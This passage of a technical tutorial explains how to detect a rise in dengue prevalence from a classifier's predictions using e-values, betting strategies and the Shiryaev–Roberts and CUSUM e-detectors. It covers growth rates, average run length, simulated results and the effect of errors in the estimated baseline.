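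One way to restore validity is to divide the multipliers by their expected value, as Tenzer and colleagues do to turn a positive function of predicted labels into an e-value. Dividing 2.27 and 0.46 by 1.065 gives 2.13 and 0.43, which average 1 before the change. But these multipliers amount to a bet that the classifier will flag 71.5% of patients, more than the 70% it would flag if all of them had dengue. On the ten patients they yield 3.2, while 1.59 and 0.70, which are both valid and right for this outbreak, yield 3.9.

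### When nobody knows how large the change will be

So far Skeptic has known that prevalence would rise to 68%. A real outbreak could be smaller, and then a bet on 68% may fail even though it is valid. Suppose prevalence rises to 40% and the classifier flags 39 of the next 100 patients, about as many as expected. A bet on 40% turns a wealth of 1 into 1.9, while the bet on 68% turns it into 0.03 because its stakes are so large that the losses on the 61 negatives outweigh the gains on the 39 positives.

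One remedy is to divide the starting money among several suspected prevalences, let each portion grow or shrink separately, and add them up. The total is still an e-process because, whenever monitoring stops, each portion's expected value is no greater than its starting amount, so the total's expected value is at most 1. After the ten patients' predictions, each unit bet on 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% becomes 1.7, 2.6, 3.4, 4.0 or 4.3, respectively. Splitting the money equally gives the average, 3.2, compared with 3.9 for a bettor who knew the true prevalence. For the smaller outbreak, the average after 100 patients is 0.65, which is poor but leaves far more to bet with than 0.03.

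The average of five wealths is always at least a fifth of the largest, so in the worst case the best bet has to reach 100 instead of 20 before the alarm. This factor of five doesn't grow with the number of patients, and the clinic can lower it by leaving out implausible prevalences or giving them less money. Evans and G'Sell spread their bets over prevalences from 60% to 80%, which correspond to a 3.5-fold to 9-fold rise in dengue. In their simulated jump to 68%, this did about as well as knowing the new prevalence, probably because all the values in that range lead to similar bets.

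Skeptic has to average the wealths, not the multipliers. Since e(x) is a straight-line function of π_new, averaging the multipliers for 40% and 80% after each patient is the same as betting on 60% every time, which loses the protection against a wrong guess.

Ramdas and Wang describe another remedy, the plug-in method. Before each observation, the analyst estimates the new distribution from the earlier ones and bets on the estimate. They suggest the posterior mean, which averages the candidates using prior weights updated with the data so far. For label shift, this is the same as dividing the money among the candidates. After some patients, the portion on each prevalence is proportional to its posterior probability. Because e(x) is linear in π_new, the next patient multiplies the total by the e-value for the average prevalence, weighted by those portions. The five-way bet starts at an average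 of 60%. After the ten patients, the portions on 70% and 80% are the largest, and the total responds to the next patient like a single bet on 64%.

A bettor can also adjust η directly. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas would ideally use the constant bet that would have earned the most on all the data, but nobody can know this bet in advance. They therefore calculate the best bet for the data so far and place it on the next observation. A quick approximation, in the clinic's notation, is

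η = (mean score so far − π_old) / (variance so far + (mean score so far − π_old)²)

The stake η grows as the average score moves away from π_old and shrinks as the variance of the scores increases. The ten scores in the table have a mean of 0.474 and a variance of 0.078, so η for the eleventh patient is 1.61, which corresponds to a suspected prevalence of 64%.

The estimates are erratic after only a few patients, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas cap the bet at a fraction of the allowed range. Without a cap, an early run of high scores could lead to a bet on 100%. A patient with a score of 0 would then reduce the wealth to zero, and no later evidence could raise it again.

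According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), how well such methods perform depends mainly on the strategy for choosing the bets. Still, a clinic doesn't have to find the single best strategy. In a simulation with 1,000 observations, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that several adaptive strategies accumulated similar wealth and differed mainly in how much computation they needed. The larger risk is an unhedged fixed bet, like the one on 68% when prevalence reaches only 40%.

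The clinic may also want to detect a fall in prevalence. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas hedge by splitting the money between a bet that the mean is higher and a bet that it is lower. With half the money on 68% and half on 10%, the two bets reach 3.9 and 0.19 after the ten patients' predictions, so the total is their average, 2.05. Splitting the money at most halves the total compared with putting it all on the winning side, so either bet is enough for an alarm if it reaches 40. Again, the two bets need separate accounts, because averaging their multipliers would produce a single bet on 39%, which loses money when prevalence falls.

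### The bet has to come before the observation

All these methods keep to the rule that each bet is fixed before its outcome is known. Suppose Skeptic broke the rule by looking at each prediction first and then picking the most favourable prevalence. After a positive, the best choice is 100%, which pays 0.70/0.336 = 2.08. After a negative, it is 0%, which pays 0.82/0.664 = 1.23. Both multipliers are above 1, so the wealth rises whatever happens. With no change at all, the expected multiplier is

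0.336 × 2.08 + 0.664 × 1.23 = 0.70 + 0.82 = 1.52

Even an unbroken run of negatives would take the wealth past 20 at the fifteenth patient. The false-alarm probability is 100%.

Subtler versions of the mistake are easier to make. An analyst might estimate the new prevalence from all patients, including today's, then use the estimate to score today's patient. Or the analyst might compute the final wealth for every possible prevalence and report the highest. This second approach is the generalized likelihood ratio. Evans and G'Sell mention it as an alternative to spreading the bets, but note that its average time to a false alarm is typically harder to control. The wealth for each fixed prevalence has an expected value of 1, but the maximum has a higher expected value, so a threshold of 20 no longer limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. A detector can still use the maximum if its threshold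 is calibrated in some other way.

Choi allows analysts to estimate the proposed change from a pilot batch, as long as none of that batch enters the test. A clinic could set aside its first 50 patients to estimate the new prevalence and start betting with the 51st. The test would be valid, but data from those 50 patients would be wasted because they add nothing to the wealth. A plug-in bet uses each patient twice, first to settle the current bet and then to update the estimate for the next one.

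The following procedure divides the betting money across a grid of prevalences and uses logarithms so that a long product doesn't overflow or underflow.

```
Before monitoring, choose:
    alpha                      for example 0.05
    pi_old                     prevalence before any change
    pi[1], ..., pi[G]          suspected prevalences, above and below pi_old
    w[1], ..., w[G]            positive weights that add up to 1

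for g = 1 to G:
    eta[g] = (pi[g] - pi_old) / (pi_old * (1 - pi_old))
    L[g] = 0                   log-wealth of bet g

for each new patient x:
    s = score(x)
    for g = 1 to G:
        L[g] = L[g] + log(1 + eta[g] * (s - pi_old))
    S = w[1] * exp(L[1]) + ... + w[G] * exp(L[G])
    if S >= 1 / alpha:
        report evidence of a change and stop
```

The grid should leave out 0% and 100% so that no score can reduce a bet's wealth to zero. For a classifier that outputs only classes, let q[g] be the share of cases predicted positive at prevalence pi[g], and let q_old be that share at pi_old. For the dengue classifier, q[g] = 0.18 + 0.52 · pi[g]. Each positive prediction adds log(q[g]/q_old) to L[g], and each negative prediction adds log((1 − q[g])/(1 − q_old)).

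For an adaptive bet, the program stores a single log-wealth instead of the grid. It calculates η from the stored scores, reads the new patient's score, updates the log-wealth, and only then adds the new score to the store.

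## How does the test become an alarm, and how quickly does it respond?

After a change, a good bet increases the logarithm of Skeptic's wealth by an average amount per patient called the growth rate. This rate determines roughly how long a monitor takes to detect the change. Before any change, the same bet loses money, so a monitor that runs for months also needs a way to restart.

### Growth rate and waiting time

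Let z be whatever the clinic observes for each patient, such as a diagnosis, a score or a predicted class. If the bet is on the right new distribution, the multiplier is P_new(z)/P_old(z), and the growth rate is

g = Σ P_new(z) · ln(P_new(z) / P_old(z))

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the wealth by 2.72.

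The likelihood ratio has the highest expected logarithm of all e-values for a single patient. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for e-processes at any stopping time, and uses the likelihood ratio to stop AI agents early when the scores of their intermediate steps suggest that the final answer will be wrong.

If the clinic learned every diagnosis, the growth rate in the outbreak would be

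g = 0.68 · ln(0.68/0.30) + 0.32 · ln(0.32/0.70) = 0.306

With only the classifier's predictions, it is

g = 0.534 · ln(0.534/0.336) + 0.466 · ln(0.466/0.664) = 0.082

The wealth has to reach 1/α, which takes ln(1/α) nats, so the waiting time is about ln(1/α)/g. For α = 0.05, the clinic needs ln 20 = 3.00 nats, which takes about 10 patients if the test uses diagnoses and about 37 if it uses predictions. Overshooting the threshold can add up to six patients to the wait with predictions, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of roughly 30 patients.

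A stricter test adds little delay, because the wait grows with the logarithm of the threshold. Lowering α from 5% to 1% lengthens the wait with predictions from 37 patients to 56. A smaller outbreak takes much longer to detect, because the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the change in prevalence. If prevalence rises only to 40%, the growth rate with predictions is 0.0059, and the wait is about 500 patients.

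The estimate of 500 patients assumes a bet on 40% prevalence. A bet on the wrong prevalence grows more slowly than a bet on the correct one, and the difference per patient equals the divergence of the true new distribution from the one the bettor expected. In the smaller outbreak, the bet on 68% fails because this difference exceeds the correct bet's growth by 0.037 nats per patient.

### Why a weaker classifier can only slow detection

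The data-processing inequality states that passing data from two distributions through the same process, even a random one, can't increase the divergence between them. Under label shift, the class produces the features through P(X|Y), which stays the same before and after the change. The features then determine the score, and the score determines the prediction. So the growth rate can only stay the same or fall at each step from the class to the prediction.

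The prediction is computed from the features, so any e-value computed from the prediction is also an e-value computed from the features. The features' likelihood ratio has the highest expected logarithm of all such e-values, so the prediction's likelihood ratio can match that expected logarithm but not exceed it. If the scores are correct, using them instead of the features loses nothing, because the features' likelihood ratio depends only on the score.

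The table applies the formula to the outbreak. It includes a rapid antigen test, which detects one of the virus's proteins. Evans and G'Sell give this test a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of about 99%. The classifier in the last row is invented.

| Observed for each patient | Growth rate (nats) | Patients needed to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| True diagnosis | 0.306 | 10 |
| Rapid antigen test (70%, 99%) | 0.167 | 18 |
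| Dengue classifier's prediction (70%, 82%) | 0.082 | 37 |
| Weaker classifier's prediction (60%, 82%) | 0.056 | 54 |

The inequality explains the order of the last two rows. An analyst could imitate the weaker classifier by taking the dengue classifier's output, clearing a random 16% of the patients it flags and flagging a random 3.5% of those it clears. This is a fixed random process, so it can't speed up detection. Sometimes neither of two classifiers is a degraded copy of the other, for example when one has better sensitivity and the other better specificity. The inequality then doesn't rank them, and the clinic has to compute both growth rates.

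However poor the classifier is, the false-alarm guarantee holds as long as the multipliers average 1 before the change.

### A single e-process is slow to notice a late change

So far, the outbreak has begun with the first patient. Suppose instead that the clinic monitors 1,000 patients in ordinary times first. Before the change, the bet on 68% loses on average

0.336 · ln(0.336/0.534) + 0.664 · ln(0.664/0.466) = 0.079

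nats per patient. After 1,000 patients, the logarithm of the wealth is about −79, which is a wealth of about 10⁻³⁴. When the outbreak comes, the wealth grows by 0.082 nats per patient, so it takes about 960 patients to get back to 1 and another 37 to reach 20. The clinic therefore detects the outbreak about 1,000 patients late.

Dividing the money among several prevalences reduces the problem. If it is split equally among 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, the portion on 40% loses only about 0.006 nats per patient in ordinary times. After the outbreak begins, that portion alone would bring the average to 20 in about 270 patients. This is much faster, but it still takes seven times as long as a bet started on the day the outbreak began.

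### A new account for every patient

Nobody knows the right day, so the remedy is to start a bet on every day. Skeptic receives an extra dollar before each patient and opens a new account with it. All accounts make the same bet, so each patient multiplies all of them by the same e-value, e_t. There are two classical ways to summarize the accounts, both starting from 0:

- Shiryaev–Roberts: R_t = e_t · (R_{t−1} + 1)
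- CUSUM (cumulative sum): C_t = e_t · max(C_{t−1}, 1)

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the total in all accounts, and the CUSUM statistic is the largest balance in any one account. If every old account holds less than a dollar, the newest has the largest balance, and the maximum in the formula discards the past losses. The clinic can compute either statistic from its previous value and the new e-value, so it doesn't have to store the accounts.

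After ten negative predictions in a row, the wealth in a single account is down to 0.03, while the CUSUM statistic is 0.70 and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is 2.3. If an outbreak starts with the next patient, the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics have almost no earlier losses to recover.

For the ten patients with six positive predictions, the single account reaches 3.9. It is also the largest account, so the CUSUM statistic is 3.9 too. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic reaches 22.7, which is above 20, but Skeptic has paid in ten dollars, so this is weaker evidence than turning one dollar into 22.7.

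Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, generalize both statistics. An e-detector is a non-negative running statistic M, starting at 0, such that if nothing has changed,

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] for every stopping time τ

If there is no shift, the expected value of an e-process is at most 1 whenever we stop, while the expected value of an e-detector is at most the expected number of observations so far. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an e-detector because it sums e-processes, one started at each observation, and each has an expected value of at most 1. The CUSUM statistic is also an e-detector because it takes the largest of these e-processes, which is never more than their sum.

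The false-alarm guarantee takes one line to prove. Suppose the monitor raises the alarm at the first time N when M reaches 1/α. If nothing has changed, then

E[N] ≥ E[M_N] ≥ 1/α

E[N] is the average run length, the expected number of observations before a false alarm when no change occurs. A threshold of 500 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 500 patients. The proof requires only that each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given everything before it, so the patients don't have to be independent or identically distributed.

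An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so a clinic that doesn't know the size of the outbreak can run one statistic for each suspected prevalence and average them. Taking the largest is not valid in general, as Shin and colleagues warn. The procedure for a grid of prevalences needs only small changes:

```
Before monitoring, choose pi_old, eta[1..G] and w[1..G] as before,
and a target run length B; set M[g] = 0 for every g

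for each new patient x:
    s = score(x)
    for g = 1 to G:
        e = 1 + eta[g] * (s - pi_old)
        M[g] = e * (M[g] + 1)        for CUSUM: e * max(M[g], 1)
    if w[1] * M[1] + ... + w[G] * M[G] >= B:
        raise the alarm
```

### Average run length is not a false-alarm probability

The threshold of 20 for a single e-process limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. An e-detector is practically certain to raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. With the same threshold, it only guarantees an average of at least 20 patients before a false alarm, which would be useless in practice. Even with a threshold of 500, a clinic that sees 50 patients a day could have a false alarm about every ten days.

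An average can also hide an unpleasant distribution. A rule that raises the alarm at the first patient half the time, and otherwise at the 999th, has an average run length of 500. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors can't behave like this. If the threshold is b and nothing has changed, then

P(alarm within t observations) ≤ t/b

With b = 500, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% within the first 25 patients and at most 20% within the first 100. If the monitoring period depends on the data, the same bound holds with the period's expected length in place of t. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying the bound for every such period is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold of b.

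If the bound holds only for fixed periods, it doesn't guarantee an average run length of γ. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) gives the example of an alarm that is equally likely to sound at each time from 1 to γ. Its probability of sounding within t observations is exactly t/γ, but its average run length is only (γ + 1)/2, or about 250 for γ = 500.

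Some clinics may prefer to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for instance if an alarm leads to an expensive investigation. Shin and colleagues point out that Skeptic can do this by putting less money in later accounts, so that all the deposits total at most one dollar. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For example, if the account opened at patient j starts with 1/(j(j+1)) dollars, the deposits add up to 1. An account opened after 1,000 patients then starts with about a millionth of a dollar and needs an extra 13.8 nats, or 168 patients, to make up the difference. The outbreak would be detected about 205 patients late, compared with about 1,000 for a single e-process.

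When every deposit is one dollar, the average delay has an upper limit that doesn't depend on when the change occurs. Shin and colleagues prove that the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic takes no longer on average to raise an alarm after a change than a single account opened at the moment of the change, even if the data just before the change were as unfavourable as possible. A single account needs about ln(b)/g observations, so doubling the average run length adds at most about ln(2)/g to the limit, or 8.4 patients with the dengue predictions.

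Other methods can't improve much on this when the target run length is large. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) studies observations between 0 and 1 whose mean changes. As the target run length γ grows, every method's worst-case delay is, to leading order, at least ln(γ) divided by the smallest divergence between the new distribution and any distribution allowed before the change. A mixture of Shiryaev–Roberts statistics attains this limit.

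### A detector built from classifier scores

Evans and G'Sell had already built a CUSUM detector for label shift. For each patient, they compute the likelihood ratio from the classifier's score, update the statistic and compare it with a threshold. If the new prevalence is unknown, they average the running products of these ratios over a range of prevalences. They do this for every starting point in a window of recent patients and take the largest average.

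Their main theorem compares two detectors with the same update rule and threshold, one using the true likelihood ratio as its score and the other using an estimate from m training examples. The difference between the detectors' expected alarm times, for both average run length and detection delay, is at most of the order of the total variation distance between the distributions of the true and estimated ratios. This distance measures how much the two densities differ overall. As it shrinks with more training data, the two detectors behave more alike.

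Under a further condition, Evans and G'Sell also bound the difference by the average error of the likelihood ratio plus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the dengue outbreak, an error in the score becomes 1.81 times as large in the likelihood ratio, so better scores directly improve the detector. But "of the order of" means up to an unknown constant, so a clinic with 1,000 labelled patients can't use the theorem to calculate how far its average run length will be from the target.

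The theorem also requires the ratios to have continuous distributions, so it does not cover hard predictions. With hard predictions instead of scores, a detector's expected alarm times approach those of a detector with true labels only if sensitivity and specificity both approach 100%. For the version that averages over prevalences, the paper proves convergence but not its rate.

One of the paper's examples suggests that detection speed depends on classifier quality even when the estimates never converge to the truth. It compares a linear classifier with wrong assumptions to a more flexible quadratic one in 150 dimensions. The linear classifier was more accurate with little training data and the quadratic one with plenty, and in each case the more accurate classifier also gave the faster detector.

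In Scenario 1, a simulation where label shift holds exactly, the positive class rises from 40% to 70%. Each input has two normally distributed features. Their means are 0 in the negative class and 1.5 in the positive class, and the classifier assumes that both classes have the same covariances. Evans and G'Sell gave the features of the positive class a variance of 1, 2 or 4, while those of the negative class always had a variance of 1. These are the average delays with 1,000 training examples and an average run length of about 500:

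| Detector | Variance 1 | Variance 2 | Variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with the true likelihood ratio | 29.0 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| CUSUM with classifier scores | 28.8 | 34.0 | 41.8 |
| CUSUM with a general density-ratio estimate | 33.4 | 43.3 | 73.3 |
| Repeated nonparametric tests on the scores | 35.0 | 42.4 | 52.1 |

When the classifier's assumption is correct, the scores do as well as the true likelihood ratio, since the difference of 0.2 is within simulation error. The nonparametric method takes six observations longer because it tests for any change in the distribution of the scores and doesn't use the label-shift assumption. When the classifier's assumption is badly wrong, the delay is 25% above the optimum. More training data doesn't help, as the delay is still 41.9 with 5,000 examples, but the scores are still the best practical option. This detector does much worse in a second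 scenario, where the label-shift assumption itself is false.

### The simulated dengue outbreaks

Evans and G'Sell had data on 5,720 patients and simulated two dengue outbreaks with the 4,720 they had not used to train the classifier. In one outbreak, prevalence jumps from 30% to 68%, and in the other it rises smoothly over 100 patients. The classifier scores a random patient with dengue higher than a random patient without it about 80% of the time.

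The table shows the average delay after the jump for three average run lengths. All rows labelled CUSUM use the same update rule. Unless stated otherwise, the detector is given the new prevalence, 68%.

| Method | Run length 500 | Run length 700 | Run length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, true diagnoses | 11.7 | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| CUSUM, rapid antigen test | 19.5 | 23.2 | 24.7 |
| CUSUM, scores, new prevalence only known to be 60–80% | 25.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
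| CUSUM, scores | 26.3 | 29.1 | 31.7 |
| CUSUM, predictions at threshold 0.33 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 37.5 |
| Nonparametric tests on scores | 36.2 | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| CUSUM, predictions at threshold 0.5 | 41.2 | 49.7 | 56.0 |
| Nonparametric tests on distances from training data | 63.0 | 72.3 | 81.7 |
| CUSUM, general density-ratio estimate | 1,295 | 1,745 | 2,305 |

The benchmark in the first row is stronger than the one in Scenario 1, which used the true likelihood ratio of the features. This one uses the diagnoses, so no detector limited to the features can match it.

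The delays for diagnoses, rapid tests and predictions follow the order of their growth rates. At a run length of 500, replacing scores with predictions adds 16% to the delay if the classifier's threshold is 0.33, and 57% if it is 0.5. A threshold of 0.33 maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, so a clinic that can keep only yes-or-no predictions has good reason to prefer it to the conventional 0.5. The last method is useless because it takes longer to raise the alarm during an outbreak than in ordinary times.

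Every method Evans and G'Sell tried was slower to detect the gradual outbreak than the sudden one, though they judged the delays reasonable. The bet's growth rate helps explain why. If prevalence rises in a straight line over 100 patients and the detector uses predictions to bet on a prevalence of 68%, the bet loses money on average until prevalence reaches about 49%, halfway through the rise. A bet on a smaller outbreak would start to gain earlier. The CUSUM rule limits these early losses by repeatedly discarding accounts that have lost money.

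### What a guaranteed threshold costs

All these delays depend on thresholds that Evans and G'Sell set by simulation. They generated many streams without a change and chose the threshold that gave the desired average run length. An e-detector with a threshold of 500 guarantees an average run length of at least 500 without simulation, but if the true average is far above 500, the clinic detects a shift later than it would with a lower threshold.

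For CUSUM, a threshold of 500 is very conservative. Shin and colleagues illustrate this with e-values that always equal 1. The CUSUM statistic then stays at 1, so any threshold above 1 prevents false alarms. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic instead rises by 1 with each observation and reaches 500 exactly at the 500th.

In realistic cases too, the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold is not far below the average run length. If the e-values average exactly 1 before a change, the average run length equals the statistic's average value at the alarm. For the dengue predictions and a threshold of 500, that average is at least 500 and less than 800, because the statistic was below 500 one patient earlier, and a positive prediction only adds 1 to it and then multiplies the sum by 1.59.

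The next table compares the options for the dengue predictions. The figures are estimates from standard approximations for random walks, with sensitivity taken to be exactly 70% and specificity exactly 82%. The delays are for an outbreak that begins with the first patient.

| Detector | Threshold | Average run length | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, simulated threshold | about 28 | 500 | about 33 |
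| Shiryaev–Roberts, guaranteed threshold | 500 | about 600 | about 41 |
| CUSUM, guaranteed threshold | 500 | about 9,000 | about 68 |

The first row is close to the 30.5 patients that Evans and G'Sell measured, although they used slightly different multipliers. With Shiryaev–Roberts, the guarantee delays the alarm by about eight patients. A single account opened on the day of the outbreak would need at least 76 patients to reach 500. Most of the difference comes from the many accounts opened in the following days, whose balances also count towards the total.

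Simulations by Shin and colleagues support the same conclusion. The probability of a positive outcome rose from 50% to 60%, and the target run length was 500. A CUSUM detector that was given the new probability had a worst average delay of 91 observations. A generalized likelihood ratio detector, which estimates the new probability from the data, had a worst average delay of 124. Both thresholds were set by simulation. The Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector was given only a range for the new probability, 51% to 99%, and used the guaranteed threshold. Its worst average delay was still below 124, and it had the fewest false alarms in most settings.

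The two statistics also perform differently on real data. Shin and colleagues looked for an improvement in the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that LeBron James rejoined in 2014. They used the points difference in each game and a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games. Shiryaev–Roberts raised the alarm in March 2015, while CUSUM, with the same threshold, raised it in February 2016. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend Shiryaev–Roberts whenever the threshold is set by the guarantee.

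The reliability of a simulated threshold depends on how closely the simulation matches real use. Evans and G'Sell drew independently from thousands of labelled patients. In a real clinic, patients from the same household may arrive together, and the mix of other fevers may vary with the season. A threshold based on independent draws can then give a shorter average run length than intended. The guaranteed threshold allows for such dependence, as long as each e-value averages at most 1 given the patients before it.

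## What happens when the no-change state is only estimated?

Every guarantee so far requires each e-value to average at most 1 before a change. To set its payoffs, the clinic needs the average score or the predicted-positive share before a change, which it can only estimate from a limited number of old records. A small error in that estimate matters little over a few dozen patients, but over thousands it can trigger an alarm even when nothing has changed.

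### Only the average score has to be right

By the betting formula, the two-class e-value averages 1 + η · (mean score − π_old) before a change. The guarantee therefore holds even if individual scores are badly calibrated, as long as their mean is π_old.

Suppose a classifier gives half of the patients a score of 0.2 and the other half a score of 0.4, but 10% of the first group and 50% of the second have dengue. Every score is wrong, but the average score matches the prevalence of 30%. A bet on a prevalence of 68% multiplies the wealth by 0.82 for half of the patients and by 1.18 for the other half, which averages to 1. The poor calibration only slows detection. In the outbreak, the wealth takes about 60 patients to reach 20, compared with about 45 with the correct scores of 0.1 and 0.5.

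If the mean score in ordinary times differs from the prevalence, the clinic can subtract the mean score instead of π_old. To estimate this mean, it needs only the scores of patients who came before any change and whose records the developers didn't use for training. Diagnoses help the clinic choose a good stake, but the false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on them. So it may be easy to collect more data for the estimate, if the clinic is sure those patients came in ordinary times.

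The condition must hold for each patient given the earlier ones. If the scores average 0.30 over a year but 0.33 in every rainy season, a bet on a rise is better than fair for months at a time.

### A small error compounds

Suppose the clinic takes the mean score to be 0.30 when it is really 0.31. For a bet on 68%, the expected multiplier is 1 + 1.81 × 0.01, or about 1.018. Call the excess ε. Dividing the wealth after t patients by (1 + ε)^t gives an e-process again, and Ville's inequality for this corrected wealth leads to

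P(false alarm within t patients) ≤ α · (1 + ε)^t

With α = 5% and ε = 0.018, the bound is about 30% after 100 patients. After about 167 patients it exceeds 100% and is useless. The same reasoning applies to the Shiryaev–Roberts detector. With a threshold of 500, the bound on the probability of a false alarm within 100 patients rises from 20% to 56%.

The real false-alarm rate can be much lower, because a bet on a large change still loses money in most runs. Suppose the classifier with scores of 0.1 and 0.5 gives the higher score to 52.5% of ordinary patients, for a mean of 0.31. For a bet that this share has risen to 68%, raising the wealth to the power 0.73 brings the expected multiplier back to 1, so the probability that the original wealth ever reaches 20 is at most about 11%. A bet on a small change is less protected because it loses money more slowly when nothing has changed.

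### An adaptive bet finds the error

With m null observations, the standard error of the estimated mean is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation. For the predicted-positive share of 33.6%, 1,000 earlier patients give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the estimate is wrong, new patients differ from the assumed null state even when nothing has changed. An adaptive bettor can then grow its wealth by betting on the direction of the error, just as it would in a real outbreak. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) warn of this in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* for tests that rank new scores against a fixed sample.

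For a small difference d between the true and assumed means, the best bet grows by about d²/(2σ²) nats per patient. Since d = zσ/√m, this is z²/(2m), and the wealth reaches 1/α after about

2m · ln(1/α) / z²

patients. For m = 1,000 and α = 0.05, that is about 6,000 patients if the error is one standard error and about 1,500 if it is two. At 50 patients a day, the false alarm would come after four months or one month. An estimate misses by more than one standard error about 32% of the time, and by more than two about 5% of the time. Because σ cancels, a better classifier doesn't postpone the false alarm, but more null data do.

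This approximation ignores the extra observations needed to learn which bet to place. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) cites a bound on the expected stopping time of one adaptive strategy, of order (1/Δ²) · ln(1/(αΔ²)), where Δ is the size of the departure from the null. The extra Δ² inside the logarithm increases the bound when the departure is small. Ramdas (2026), in *Log-optimal two-sample testing by betting*, proves that a bettor who spreads the money evenly over all betting fractions loses at most ln(t + 1) nats of log wealth after t observations, compared with the best fixed fraction. If the bettor lost the full ln(t + 1) nats, the 6,000 patients would rise to about 26,000, and the 1,500 to about 5,800.

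### A bound from total variation

Tenzer and colleagues prove a bound that covers every kind of error in the estimated null distribution. Their test uses a batch of labelled and unlabelled data at each step. If P is the true null distribution of all the data up to step t, and P̂ is the estimated one, then

P(false alarm within t steps) ≤ α + d_TV(P, P̂)

The total variation distance d_TV between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to α under the estimated distribution P̂. Under the true distribution P, that probability is therefore at most α + d_TV(P, P̂).

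To use this result, an analyst has to know the distance or at least an upper limit on it. For binary features and labels, Tenzer and colleagues derive a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

d_TV ≤ 2√t · (n · √(K₁/(2M₁)) + N · √(K₂/(2M₂)))

K₁ = 4 ln 2 + ln(2t/δ), K₂ = 2 ln 2 + ln(2t/δ)

Each step tests n labelled and N unlabelled points, and supplies M₁ labelled and M₂ unlabelled null samples for improving the estimate. In their label-shift simulations, n is 15, one setting of N is 30, and the test runs for 500 steps. If we allow a generous 10,000 null samples of each kind per step and set δ = 0.05, K₁ is 12.7 and K₂ is 11.3, so the limit is

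44.7 × (0.378 + 0.713) ≈ 49

This limit is uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Bringing it below 1 would take about 24 million null samples of each kind at every step, and bringing it below 0.05 would take about 9.5 billion.

The limit is so weak because it adds up a worst-case error for every data point at every step. It also assumes null data keep accumulating, so the estimate improves as the test runs and the total error grows only with √t. With a fixed set of old records, the total error would grow in proportion to t. Tenzer and colleagues describe a general upper bound on the distance as an open question. In their experiments with real data, they learned the null distribution from the data and checked the false-alarm rate empirically.

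For a clinic that records one predicted class per patient, we can approximate the distance directly by treating the number of positives as normally distributed. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 null observations and its estimate is off by one standard error. After 100 patients, the distance is about 0.13, which raises the false-alarm bound from 5% to 18%. After 1,000 patients, the distance is about 0.38 and the bound is 43%. These bounds hold for any betting strategy. To keep the increase in the bound to five percentage points, the clinic would need about 64 null observations for every patient it monitors.

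### When the spread matters too

A test that bets on observed outcomes can need more than a correct average. Choi demonstrates this with a regression model, which predicts a number instead of a class. For each input, the model gives a normal distribution with a mean and a variance, and the e-value compares the observed outcome's probability under a proposed shift with its probability under the model. Choi generated outcomes with no shift and with the mean that the model predicted, but changed their variance. With α = 5%, the false-alarm rates were:

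| True variance relative to the assumed variance | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 times | 3.2% |
| 2 times | 36.45% |
| 4 times | 90.65% |

The proposed shift increased the overall variance of outcomes from 2 to 3, so the multiplier grows faster and faster as outcomes move away from the centre. If the real variance is larger than the assumed variance, large multipliers occur too often and the average multiplier rises above 1. When the variance was smaller than assumed, the test was conservative.

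With two classes, the payoff is a linear function of the score, so the spread of the scores doesn't affect the average payoff. The dengue test therefore wouldn't fail in this way, although a mean score of 0.31 instead of 0.30 would still be a problem. Choi's guarantee holds only if the model is calibrated, or at least if the e-value averages no more than 1 at each input, and Choi recommends checking calibration before deployment.

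### Betting against an upper limit

One remedy is to bet against the highest null share that the old data make plausible. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use this approach to monitor a classifier's error rate when labels are available. They calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate on the old data and a lower one for the error rate on the new data. They update the lower limit after each observation, so it must hold at all times simultaneously. The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus a tolerance, which can be zero. If the upper limit fails with probability at most δ_S and the lower limit with probability at most δ_T, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. They typically split this total equally between the two limits.

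The dengue classifier flagged 33.6% of 1,000 ordinary patients, and a normal approximation gives an upper 97.5% limit of 36.5% for the true share flagged without a change. A bet on 68% prevalence against this limit multiplies the wealth by 0.534/0.365 = 1.46 after a positive and by 0.466/0.635 = 0.73 after a negative. The expected multiplier is at most 1 if the true share is 36.5% or less. With an alarm threshold of 40, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues. Half of that covers the chance that the true share is above the limit, and the other half covers the chance that the wealth reaches 40 even though the limit is correct.

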